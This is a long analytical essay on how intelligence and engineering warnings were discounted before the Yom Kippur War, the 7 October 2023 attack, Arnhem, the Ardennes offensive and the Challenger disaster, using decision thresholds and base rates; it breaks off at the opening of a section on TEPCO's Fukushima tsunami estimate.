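The Agranat Commission put most of the blame on Zeira and Shalev. It faulted them for adhering rigidly to the conception and for failing to take "additional measures" that might have revealed more, almost certainly a reference to the listening devices. It recommended dismissing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar.

The commission found that, although his intelligence chief had misinformed him, Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, when the armies facing Israel were fully ready, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if their intentions were still unclear. In effect, it set a low threshold for mobilisation, but the spring alarm had recently reminded everyone of the cost of a needless call-up. The commission was more lenient towards Dayan, saying that he had no duty to go beyond the precautions his generals recommended.

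American intelligence made the same mistake. A postmortem in December 1973, which Penney quotes, called the evidence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions "starkly" wrong. One CIA report from late September described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan with at least four divisions, and in some cases specified what individual brigades would do. Analysts discussed such reports but still judged on 4 October that major hostilities were unlikely.

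Penney gives several reasons, including that Sadat had repeatedly threatened war over the previous two years and that the Americans assumed Israel would know if anyone was about to attack it. Their agreement with Israeli intelligence was therefore not independent confirmation. An American who doubted Israel's listening devices could have been a useful check, but analysts in Washington tended to trust the Israelis much as Elazar trusted Zeira.

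### Hamas's plan for 7 October

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiry found that the division guarding the border had been overrun for about six hours, according to TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*, which relays an Israeli Army Radio report from February 2025.

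Israel had obtained a plan, which its officers called Jericho Wall, for such an attack. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that intelligence officers found a general version in 2018 and a more detailed, operational one in May 2022. The plan was to overrun the division and attack Israeli bases and communities. It went well beyond the most extreme scenario the army's Southern Command had prepared for, in which several dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points.

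Most senior officers thought the plan described a force Hamas hoped to build and no attack was imminent. Even Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. An Israeli analyst could plausibly have expected the same outcome and inferred that Hamas would hold back. But Hamas's leaders, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, disagreed with Saad and removed him from his post.

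The army discussed the plan several times without changing much. Ynet reports that at a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022, the head of the Operations Division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered war preparations based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. A Southern Command document of about 60 pages from that November included one page on a possible large attack above ground, which it called a "raid".

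Some officers who saw the detailed version did not know about the 2018 version, so they lacked an important piece of evidence. A plan that an enemy has kept improving for four years is more likely to be serious than one it has just written. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said he did not know about the plan until after the attack. Part of the failure was that warnings did not reach people who might have believed them.

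### The analyst and the border observers

Two or three fairly junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One was a warrant officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, whom the army identifies only as "V." Ynet reports that some of these warnings came up again in the weeks before the attack. Ronen Bergman and a colleague reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that a Unit 8200 analyst had warned in July that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the Gaza division praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

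Hamas trained constantly, so an exercise alone was weak evidence of an attack. The exercise's match with a captured plan was much stronger evidence that Hamas was preparing to carry out that plan, though it did not show when.

Soldiers who watched the border on camera screens, most of them young women doing national service, also said afterwards that they had reported Hamas fighters rehearsing assaults and behaving unusually near the fence, and that their superiors had dismissed the reports. Hindsight may have sharpened some of these memories.

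In September 2023 the army set up teams to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. The teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want escalation. In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and praised V.'s "intellectual courage" at a conference where the army closed its inquiries, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

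### The fence

The border barrier had cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. The army's inquiry concluded that commanders had relied too much on the barrier and left too few troops behind it. They had also been convinced that intelligence would warn them before any attack.

Trust in the fence made the plan easier to dismiss, because Hamas would have to break through in many places at once. It also made disbelief seem less risky, since the fence was supposed to stop or delay any attackers. But Hamas was planning to attack the fence. A review of the army's inquiries, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, found that in the preceding year Hamas had improved its ability to hit observation systems with rockets and explosive drones, and to breach the barrier. The fence had stopped small groups of infiltrators, but it could fail badly if attackers disabled its observation systems first.

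No published finding shows that a particular officer rejected V.'s warning because of the fence. The more direct cause seems to have been the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm for economic reasons. Senior officers also regarded Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets as the main threat, and most intelligence work on Gaza focused on them.

The closest parallel with 1973 is the expectation that intelligence would provide a warning. Ynet reports that in 2022 the Operations Directorate took no additional measures because there was no new intelligence about the plan. But Turgeman's panel found that nobody had monitored the plan continuously from August 2022 until the attack, which it called a "black hole", according to All Israel News. The lack of new reports was therefore poor reassurance. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to attacking at least twice, around the spring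 holidays of 2022 and 2023, without Israeli intelligence noticing. Those quiet holidays would have seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred.

In July 2026, Roni Numa, a retired general who heads a separate panel on Jericho Wall, criticised the idea that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, according to Israel National News. Even when the software transcribes a conversation accurately, its user may be unable to tell a boast from an order.

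### What remains disputed about 2023

In its first account, in February 2025, the army emphasised that there had been no intelligence warning. Turgeman's panel was much harsher that November. It found that various units had already had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and that the army had failed to act on it, as TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to the date of the attack and the second to Hamas's plan and preparations. Israel had plenty of warning in 2023 that Hamas might invade, but it apparently had no source like Marwan to tell it the date.

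The panel also criticised the army's investigations of itself. It reviewed 25 of them, according to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Ynet reports that it gave five the lowest grade, including the one on the night before the attack. The defence minister, Israel Katz, then ordered a re-examination of the panel's work, including how it had dealt with Jericho Wall, according to The Jerusalem Post.

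Numa's findings could settle who saw the plan and why they doubted it, but they were still unpublished in early October 2026. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had helped lead the army's inquiries, told an Israeli radio station that the army was withholding the findings for political reasons. He said they would embarrass Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when the first version of the plan surfaced, and Zamir, who had headed Southern Command. Nobody can check his claim until the findings are published.

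Numa's mandate does not cover politicians. Ynet reports that information about the plan reached the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2018, but no state commission has examined what he or his ministers did with it. On the third anniversary of the attack, critics feared that the longer Israel waited for a commission, the more evidence would disappear and the more confused testimony would become (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

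## Intelligence discounted before Arnhem and the Ardennes in 1944

Unlike Stalin and the Israeli leaders, who were trying to judge whether an enemy would start a war, the Allied commanders in western Europe in the autumn of 1944 were already fighting one. They thought they had nearly won it, because the German army had fled across France that summer after huge losses in Normandy. In September the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery sent airborne troops to seize a bridge over the Rhine at Arnhem, in the Netherlands, despite a warning that a German armoured corps was nearby. In December Hitler attacked the Americans in the Ardennes, a hilly, wooded region of Belgium and Luxembourg, while they were preparing their own offensives to its north and south.

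### How a plan raises the proof demanded of bad news

A commander who calls off an attack because of a false warning loses whatever the attack would have won. Forgoing that gain is part of C_false, the loss from acting when there is no danger, so a promising plan raises the decision threshold. Confidence that the enemy is beaten raises the threshold further by making the gain look bigger, and also lowers the prior odds that the enemy can do much harm.

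In an invented example, a commander who cancels an attack needlessly forgoes a gain of 40 units, and one who attacks a strong enemy loses 60. He should therefore cancel if the probability that the enemy is strong exceeds 40 per cent. If he initially puts that probability at 20 per cent, a warning with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 is enough to make him cancel. If the enemy instead seems to be collapsing, the possible gain might rise to 90 units and the initial probability of a strong enemy fall to 5 per cent. The threshold would then be 60 per cent, and he would need a warning with a likelihood ratio of 28.5, more than ten times as high, to cancel.

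This is rational if the enemy really is collapsing. But a commander may also count losses that have nothing to do with winning the war, such as wasted staff work or a rival's success. According to *Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a study for the RAF's Air Historical Branch, Montgomery was determined to get into Germany before the Americans. Preparing an attack can also distort how officers read the evidence, because they tend to interpret whatever the enemy does as a response to it. A high threshold for cancelling an attack does not justify rejecting less drastic measures, such as adding troops or drawing up a second plan.

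### What the Allies knew about Arnhem

Montgomery's original plan, Operation Comet, called for a single airborne division, the British 1st, to seize bridges over three rivers so that the British Second Army could advance into Germany. He got approval for it on 4 September. The next day the Allies decrypted a German order that sent parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A decrypt of 6 September placed the 9th and the headquarters of its corps, II SS Panzer Corps, in the Arnhem part of that area.

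The Allies called such decrypts Ultra and guarded them closely, but Ritchie shows that intelligence staff disguised the origin of this news and passed it down to the airborne troops. By 7 September the 1st Airborne Division's summary mentioned a broken panzer division refitting north of Arnhem, with perhaps 50 tanks, and predicted that the area would hold the equivalent of about one German division.

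The Second Army's commander, Miles Dempsey, was worried enough to propose crossing the Rhine further south, at Wesel. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem, and the British Chiefs of Staff supported him because his advance might cut the supply lines to Germany's V-2 rocket launch sites. Montgomery and Dempsey agreed to use three airborne divisions, and Operation Market Garden replaced Comet.

Over the next few days the Dutch resistance reported that elements of the 9th SS had arrived at Arnhem and that panzer troops had moved into a barracks there. On 14 September it gave British intelligence specific locations just north-east of the city. Montgomery's intelligence chief, Brigadier Edgar Williams, had some grounds for caution. No decrypt since 6 September had mentioned the corps near Arnhem, and in a chaotic retreat an order to move did not prove that the troops had arrived. But a resistance sighting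 and an intercepted order are unlikely to share the same mistake, so together they were strong evidence. Williams relied more on the argument that the two divisions were too badly damaged to matter.

The airborne troops received increasingly optimistic estimates. On 13 September a summary within the 1st Airborne Division warned of some 10,000 Germans north of Arnhem who might be one or two panzer divisions re-forming. The next day's summary concluded that the barracks at Arnhem probably held no fighting troops, because Germany was so short of men that anyone who could fight must already be at the front. This reasoning discounted reports about particular buildings on the basis of a general belief about German weakness.

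Kenneth Strong, intelligence chief to the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, took the Dutch reports seriously. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, went to Montgomery and recommended landing a second division at Arnhem, if necessary by taking one from the American landings further south. Smith later recalled that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

Montgomery wrote in his memoirs that he had known the panzer corps was near Arnhem but had wrongly supposed that it could not fight effectively. If so, he believed the report of its presence but underestimated the danger it posed.

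### Urquhart's photographs

The best-known warning came from Major Brian Urquhart, the head of intelligence for the British Airborne Corps. He told Cornelius Ryan, who wrote *A Bridge Too Far* (1974), that he had received low-level photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. He showed them to the corps commander, General Frederick Browning, who seemed uninterested and questioned whether the tanks worked. Soon afterwards Urquhart's superiors relieved him of his duties, ostensibly for medical reasons. In his 1987 memoirs, Urquhart gave himself a larger part, writing that he had requested the photographs himself to convince Browning.

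Nobody could find the pictures for decades, until one turned up in 2014 in a collection of wartime RAF photographs at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. It was taken from a Spitfire on 12 September and shows tanks parked along a track in the Deelerwoud, a wood a few miles north of Arnhem. Another officer, Major Anthony Hibbert, remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks under trees at about that date.

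Ritchie concludes that Urquhart had seen tanks but had misremembered how the RAF photographed them. The Spitfire flew at high altitude, and Urquhart probably held an enlargement. The squadron of supposed low-level experts used forward-facing cameras, which were poorly suited to searching a forest because a pilot had to fly straight at a target whose position he already knew. The same squadron flew three low-level missions on 6 September, but NCAP's *Operation Market Garden at 80*, from Britain's national collection of aerial photographs, confirms that their targets were the bridges. Urquhart may have merged his memories of these missions and the high-altitude flight.

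The tanks probably did not belong to II SS Panzer Corps. They included Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns, types that German front-line units had largely replaced. Ritchie knows of no record of such tanks in the fighting at Arnhem. The training regiment of the Hermann Goering Division had some, however, and had often exercised in the area. On 11 September the regiment received orders to send its remaining units south to Eindhoven. By late afternoon on the 12th the parking place in the wood was empty. Five days later American paratroopers met the same mixture of old tanks near Son, north of Eindhoven. Allied aircraft attacked the tanks, and the German crews fled.

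This identification is persuasive but not certain, because the surviving prints are blurred and no inventory of the regiment's tanks survives for that September. If Ritchie is right, Browning was reasonable to ask whether the tanks worked, since they may have been the regiment's least serviceable vehicles.

Browning doesn't seem to have suppressed the news about the panzer corps either. According to Ritchie, Browning told senior officers of the 1st Airborne Division about it on 7 September, and Urquhart's memoirs wrongly place the first reports after the decision to launch Market Garden. Urquhart was writing more than forty years later about a disaster he had feared, and hindsight bias could easily have led him to misremember the order of events.

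### How far the warning was correct

The airborne troops landed on 17 September, and the Germans all but destroyed the 1st Airborne Division at Arnhem. The Germans had hardly any tanks in the area on the day of the landings, so anyone who took the photographs to mean that tanks would be waiting at Arnhem would have been wrong. Most of the German armour arrived later from Germany or other fronts and did not appear in force until 19 September.

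But II SS Panzer Corps was there, and its remaining soldiers were experienced, well armed and trained to fight airborne landings. The Germans quickly gathered trainees, convalescents, sailors and retreating infantry around them. Local commanders had arranged in advance to call out such "alert units", and Ritchie thinks how quickly they did so probably contributed more than anything else to the German victory. Dempsey's fear of strong resistance was therefore a better warning than Urquhart's pictures of tanks.

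A photograph could show what was actually in the woods, which a decrypted order telling the corps where to go could not. The New York Review of Books is therefore a little too dismissive when it calls the photographs redundant on the grounds that the decrypts had already shown that the panzer divisions were close. Even so, an analyst could have misidentified the unit in this photograph.

The pictures probably could not have changed the decision. Earlier warnings had already led the Allies to treble the airborne force, and Montgomery had refused to go further even when Bedell Smith asked him to. Urquhart was a major, and his evidence was weaker than Strong's. The division already expected some armour and took anti-tank guns. A more accurate estimate of how fast the Germans could react might have made more difference, but nobody had one. In 1982 Williams told a New York Review of Books contributor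 that the Germans "always punished mistakes", but his own estimates in September 1944 had made little allowance for this.

### Radio silence before the Ardennes

In December 1944 one American corps, Troy Middleton's VIII Corps, held about 70 miles of front in the Ardennes. On 16 December the Germans attacked with a force of some thirty divisions that included two panzer armies, hoping to reach Antwerp and destroy the Allied armies to the north.

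The Germans kept strict radio silence for months before the Ardennes attack, which left the Allies with very little Ultra intelligence about it. Forrest Pogue, who had covered the battle for the US Army's official history, explained this in *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to American signals intelligence specialists. Most of the high-ranking German officers involved also knew little about the plan, some of them until a week before the attack.

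German security on the ground was just as strict. EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) describes troops entering villages in the Eifel, the German hills facing the Ardennes, only at night. They could not light cooking fires, and patrols checking on them could dismiss commanders on the spot. According to the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes*, Hitler also designed a deception plan in which troops further north openly displayed their preparations near Cologne, where the Allies expected a defensive battle. The Allies were now fighting on German soil, without the friendly civilians who had kept them informed in France and Belgium.

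There were still plenty of signs of the build-up. When Pogue began work on the official history after the war, he had an assistant collect every unit's intelligence reports from September onwards. Prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had together provided a good picture of what was happening. The picture would have been less clear at the time, when these reports were mixed with others that led nowhere, but intelligence officers had also found harmless explanations for the most important signs.

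| Sign | Allied explanation | German purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **New divisions arrive opposite VIII Corps** | Inexperienced troops are spending time in a quiet sector before moving on | Some of the divisions stay for the attack |
| **Strict orders to save fuel** | Germany is running out | Germany is saving fuel for the attack |
| **A new panzer army forms** | It will defend the approaches to the Rhine | It will lead the attack |

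Each explanation was plausible. The Americans were themselves using the Ardennes to break in new divisions, and Germany really was short of fuel. But two of the three depended on the assumption that Germany could only defend itself, and the panzer army seemed to be a response to the Allies' plan to cross the Roer, a river west of the Rhine. Pogue also blamed dependence on Ultra. Intelligence staff had grown used to getting answers from decrypts and analysed other sources less carefully. Like the Israeli leaders in 1973, they took silence as evidence of safety, reasoning that Ultra would have revealed an imminent attack.

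Middleton's corps had orders to simulate the arrival of extra American units to draw German divisions towards it. An officer who knew this could have taken the German arrivals as a sign that the deception was working.

### Dickson and Strong

Colonel Benjamin Dickson, intelligence chief of the US First Army, which included VIII Corps, later insisted that he had predicted the attack. *The Winter Counteroffensives*, the chapter on the battle in Pogue's 1954 official history, compares that claim with what Dickson wrote at the time.

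On 10 December Dickson forecast an all-out German counterattack with armour. He had noticed high morale among new prisoners and a captured order seeking soldiers who spoke "the American dialect", which he correctly linked to sabotage. But he expected the attack to come north of the Ardennes, and only after the Americans had crossed the Roer. He repeated the theory that Germany was using the sector opposite VIII Corps to give new troops front-line experience.

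In the next few days he came closer to predicting the attack. He passed on a German woman's report of troops and equipment massing around Bitburg, opposite the Ardennes, and thought the bridging equipment there might mean an offensive. On 15 December he noted that many prisoners spoke of an attack between the 17th and the 25th, but suggested it might be a limited operation to give German civilians a victory for Christmas. He then went on leave to Paris and was there when the Germans attacked.

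His commander, Courtney Hodges, made no important changes. On 13 December the First Army lent part of VIII Corps' reserve, an armoured division, to another corps for an attack. The forecast pointed north, so Hodges can hardly be blamed for not moving troops south, but he had less excuse for weakening the reserve.

Strong, who had been right to worry about Arnhem, was worried again. In the last weeks before the attack, he gave some warning of German movements towards both the Ardennes and the Strasbourg area to Eisenhower and to Omar Bradley, whose American army group included the First Army. After the war, Strong wanted Pogue to know that he had told Bedell Smith exactly what would happen. Bedell Smith passed this on and said that he himself had paid no attention, though Pogue suspected that he was being generous to Strong. But soon after the attack, Eisenhower's deputy, Arthur Tedder, said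 that Strong's section had reported the new panzer army in reserve without indicating that the Germans would use it soon.

Eisenhower was thinking about other sectors. On 14 December he released troops to attack a German pocket around Colmar, in Alsace, and at the next morning's briefing an operations officer said there was nothing to report from the Ardennes.

Bradley wrote that only "an unequivocal indication of impending attack" in the Ardennes could have made him give up his winter offensive. That standard was reasonable for giving up the offensive but far too high for keeping a reserve behind Middleton. Bradley also said nobody had warned him, including his own intelligence chief, Edwin Sibert. Sibert began his last report before the attack with "The enemy has had it". He told Pogue that nobody had been reading his reports, so he had brought in a well-known writer, Major Ralph Ingersoll,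 to liven them up.

Williams wrote that the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas if Hitler were running the war, but he discounted the possibility because he believed Field Marshal von Rundstedt, a cautious man, was now in charge. Rundstedt did have doubts about the attack plan, but Hitler overruled him. Williams wrote "How wrong I was" at the start of his next report.

### Koch's warning and Patton's contingency plan

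George Patton's Third Army was south of the Ardennes, preparing to attack in the Saar region on 19 December. His intelligence chief, Colonel Oscar Koch, did not share the general confidence. *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* (Quinn, 2013) recounts that Koch was deeply concerned about the forces Germany still had. He told Patton he had identified nine German divisions opposite VIII Corps, almost three more than faced the whole Third Army, according to HistoryNet. At least 13 others were in reserve.

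The biographer D'Este, in *December 16, 1944*, calls Koch the "lone exception" among the Allied intelligence chiefs. The Third Army's written estimates do not entirely support this. On 10 December the army thought Germany might launch a limited spoiling attack to disrupt Allied preparations. On the 13th it expected the new panzer army to strike between Aachen and Düren, north of the Ardennes. Koch may have been more precise in conversation, but few records survive of what intelligence officers told their commanders in person. *The Winter Counteroffensives* suggests judging an unrecorded warning by whether the commander changed anything, and by that test Koch did better than Dickson or Strong.

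Patton kept preparing his own attack but also told his staff to start outline plans for a threat from the north. He wrote in his diary, "We'll be in a position to meet whatever happens." Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, dates the order to at least a week before Patton met Bradley on 18 December to discuss the German offensive.

Patton could order outline plans without thinking the attack likely, because they required little more than staff time. The other commanders seem to have considered the warnings mainly in deciding whether to abandon their offensives, and they chose to continue.

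The plans proved useful. On 19 December Eisenhower met his commanders at Verdun, and Patton prepared to turn north with six divisions and attack the southern side of the German advance on the 22nd or 23rd. Zabecki thinks the turn almost certainly took longer than the 24 hours in the film *Patton*, but still considers it remarkable staff work. It also helped that Patton's staff were skilled and that nobody was attacking them. The plans did nothing to protect Middleton's men on the first day. Pogue estimates that the Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties in the battle.

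### A risk taken and a possibility ruled out

Allied commanders later described their thin line in the Ardennes as a calculated risk. This was partly true, since they could not be strong everywhere and had chosen to concentrate where the roads into Germany were best. Eisenhower had remarked that the stretched front might invite a "nasty little Kasserine", referring to an American defeat in Tunisia in 1943. The commanders had accepted the risk of an attack on that scale, but had effectively ruled out an offensive by two panzer armies because they believed that Germany lacked the fuel, that Rundstedt was too careful, and that any attack would only hasten a German defeat. Bradley replied that he had not wanted "one this big" when Bedell Smith reminded him that he had been wishing for a counterattack.

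Montgomery had heard that the panzer corps was at Arnhem, had argued about it with Dempsey and Bedell Smith, and had added two divisions before going ahead. He misjudged the risk, and some of the men who faced it knew less about it than he did. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to capture the Arnhem bridge, heard about the corps in the briefing for Comet but not in later ones, and said he had never considered it in his plan.

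Clearer photographs would therefore have added little to what Montgomery already accepted. But Eisenhower and Bradley would probably have acted on firm evidence of the German plan, since they sent two armoured divisions towards the Ardennes on the day the attack began. When the Germans attacked again in Alsace on 31 December, some Ultra intelligence was available, and Pogue says the Americans were better prepared. They had also been surprised two weeks earlier, which must have made any warning easier to believe.

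## Engineers' warnings before the Challenger and Fukushima disasters

People who run dangerous technology are supposed to stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. Before two disasters, managers slipped from asking for proof of safety to asking for proof of danger, much as Omar Bradley had wanted unequivocal evidence of a German attack before he would give up his own offensive. NASA, the American space agency, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, the morning after engineers had advised against it, and all seven people aboard died. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, asked for more research, and was still waiting for it when a tsunami struck in March 2011. Neither organisation had an enemy trying to deceive it, which is one of the better excuses for disbelief in wartime.

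### What cold did to the O-rings

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made them in segments, and each joint between segments had two thin rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the hot gas inside. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, so they had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, expected the backup to work for the first 170 milliseconds and to become less likely to work after that. If the primary ring was slow to seal, the backup might no longer be able to help.

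Cold rubber is hard and slow to spring back. Boisjoly compared using it as a seal to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After a launch in January 1985 with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), he found coal-black grease between them, which meant hot gas had blown past the primary ring. A launch at 75°F that October also left soot, but less of it.

NASA knew the joint was dangerous. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reports that since 1982 the agency had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with no reliable backup. In July 1985, after a primary seal failed in another joint, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, formally restricted further launches, but then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. That summer Boisjoly wrote a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, warning that Thiokol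 risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers in Utah agreed that this was far outside their experience. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site in Florida, wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision, so he asked the Utah engineers to prepare a recommendation and to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering.

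After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting more senior officials. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to pass them on.

The main call began three hours later. Boisjoly explained why he feared the cold, and when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

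Mulloy replied that the data did not change the reasoning behind the earlier flights. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol remained opposed. Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. He later said he thought only the people with him in Florida had heard this remark. His complaint had some force, since the engineers had no reason for choosing 53°F except that it was the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

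Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol stayed off the line for half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. The managers were somewhat reassured by tests in which a ring had sealed even with a large piece cut out of it. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

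At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. He said the cold was a concern but the evidence was inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked hot gas, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. The commission thought it highly unlikely that senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

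### Proving that it would fail

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not do it. Boisjoly had the same impression. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to him that no one could have proved that all six joints of this type would fail, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

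The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. A manager who must be 99 per cent sure of safety will launch only if the probability of disaster is below 1 per cent, while one who must be 99 per cent sure of danger will cancel only if it is above 99 per cent. Any probability in between stops the launch under the first rule and permits it under the second. Because lives are at stake and cancelling means a delay of days, the threshold for cancelling should be much closer to 1 per cent than to 99.

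McDonald testified to the commission that the data were "not totally conclusive" but that some showed things "going in the wrong direction". Under the usual rule, that evidence would have been enough to delay the launch.

Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy described the discussion as no different from many others before a launch. Both may have been sincere. NASA officials were used to questioning contractors hard, which protects the crew when a contractor wants to fly. This time the contractor wanted to wait, so the same habit put the crew in danger. Lund admitted that he had not noticed the change at the time.

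### The flights without damage

The argument about the launches at 53°F and 75°F was a poor way to judge the effect of temperature because it compared only flights with O-ring damage. NASA had usable records from 23 earlier flights, and seven showed heat damage to the O-rings in these joints. Those seven launched at 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, but a pattern appears when the other 16 flights are included.

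| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| **63°F or below** | 4 | 0 |
| **66°F or above** | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because anyone choosing the temperature cutoff can already see the results, but the evidence that cold mattered is still strong. The undamaged flights, like the correct dismissals missing from histories of surprise attack, seem uninformative one at a time, but nobody can work out a rate without them.

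In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the complete record. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature at which *Challenger* was launched, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. On these figures, launching that morning made sense only if postponing until the temperature reached 60°F was at least a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

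The 13 per cent estimate is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, so it depends on the assumption that the trend continued. It would also have failed both tests, because it is far too high to prove safety and far too low to prove danger.

NASA was badly placed to use such an estimate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the agency had long resisted calculating the probability of accidents, and its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said that "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA therefore had not collected the numbers Boisjoly needed when he tried to quantify his concern.

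### Whether the engineers' charts made their case

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, partly blamed the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had the right theory and evidence, but that none of the charts they faxed to NASA showed damage and temperature together for every flight. He thought one good graph would have made the danger obvious.

Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers had lacked the temperature data for a complete graph, and that Tufte's own graph mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also said he had misunderstood the engineers' argument, which was based on how slowly cold rubber recovers its shape, not on a correlation across flights.

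The testimony gives each side some support. Boisjoly had been trying to get more data on the rubber since October, so the gaps in the data were not all his fault. But his case that night depended heavily on how black the grease was after one flight, which left it open to the objection about the flight at 75°F. A table like the one above would have answered that objection. It might not have changed the outcome, because managers who wanted proof that the joint would fail could still have pointed out that the four coldest flights had all landed safely.

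### Normalisation of deviance

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the research of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who looked for the cause in the years before the teleconference. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described what she called the normalisation of deviance. The designers had not expected any gas to reach the O-rings. When it did, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged that there was enough margin, and flew again. Each safe return made that level of damage seem normal, and they then compared the next, slightly worse case with it. In her account, this could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

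Lund described the soot from January 1985 as "some little puff" that the joint had caught. Boisjoly explained his main concern with a chart taken unchanged from an earlier presentation, where it had set out the reasons for continuing to fly. The safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 5 per cent chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still be safe about 29 per cent of the time.

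The commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate an important customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

Vaughan better explains why the joint was still in use in 1986, and the commission better explains what happened in the half-hour break. Four Thiokol managers certainly knew that they were overriding their engineers. Boisjoly did not remember a single engineer speaking in favour of the launch. It is much less clear that the managers thought they were risking the shuttle. The case that NASA knowingly overrode the engineers is weaker, because Thiokol muted its line during the break and nobody objected afterwards. William Lucas, Marshall's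 director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He had reason to say so after the accident, and NASA officials in Florida had at least heard McDonald argue for a delay.

### TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami

In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the Pacific coast. Three earthquakes of a type that causes large tsunamis had struck along the deep trench there in about 400 years, which implies roughly a 20 per cent chance of another within 30 years. The headquarters thought such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It put the 30-year chance for any one part of the trench at about 6 per cent.

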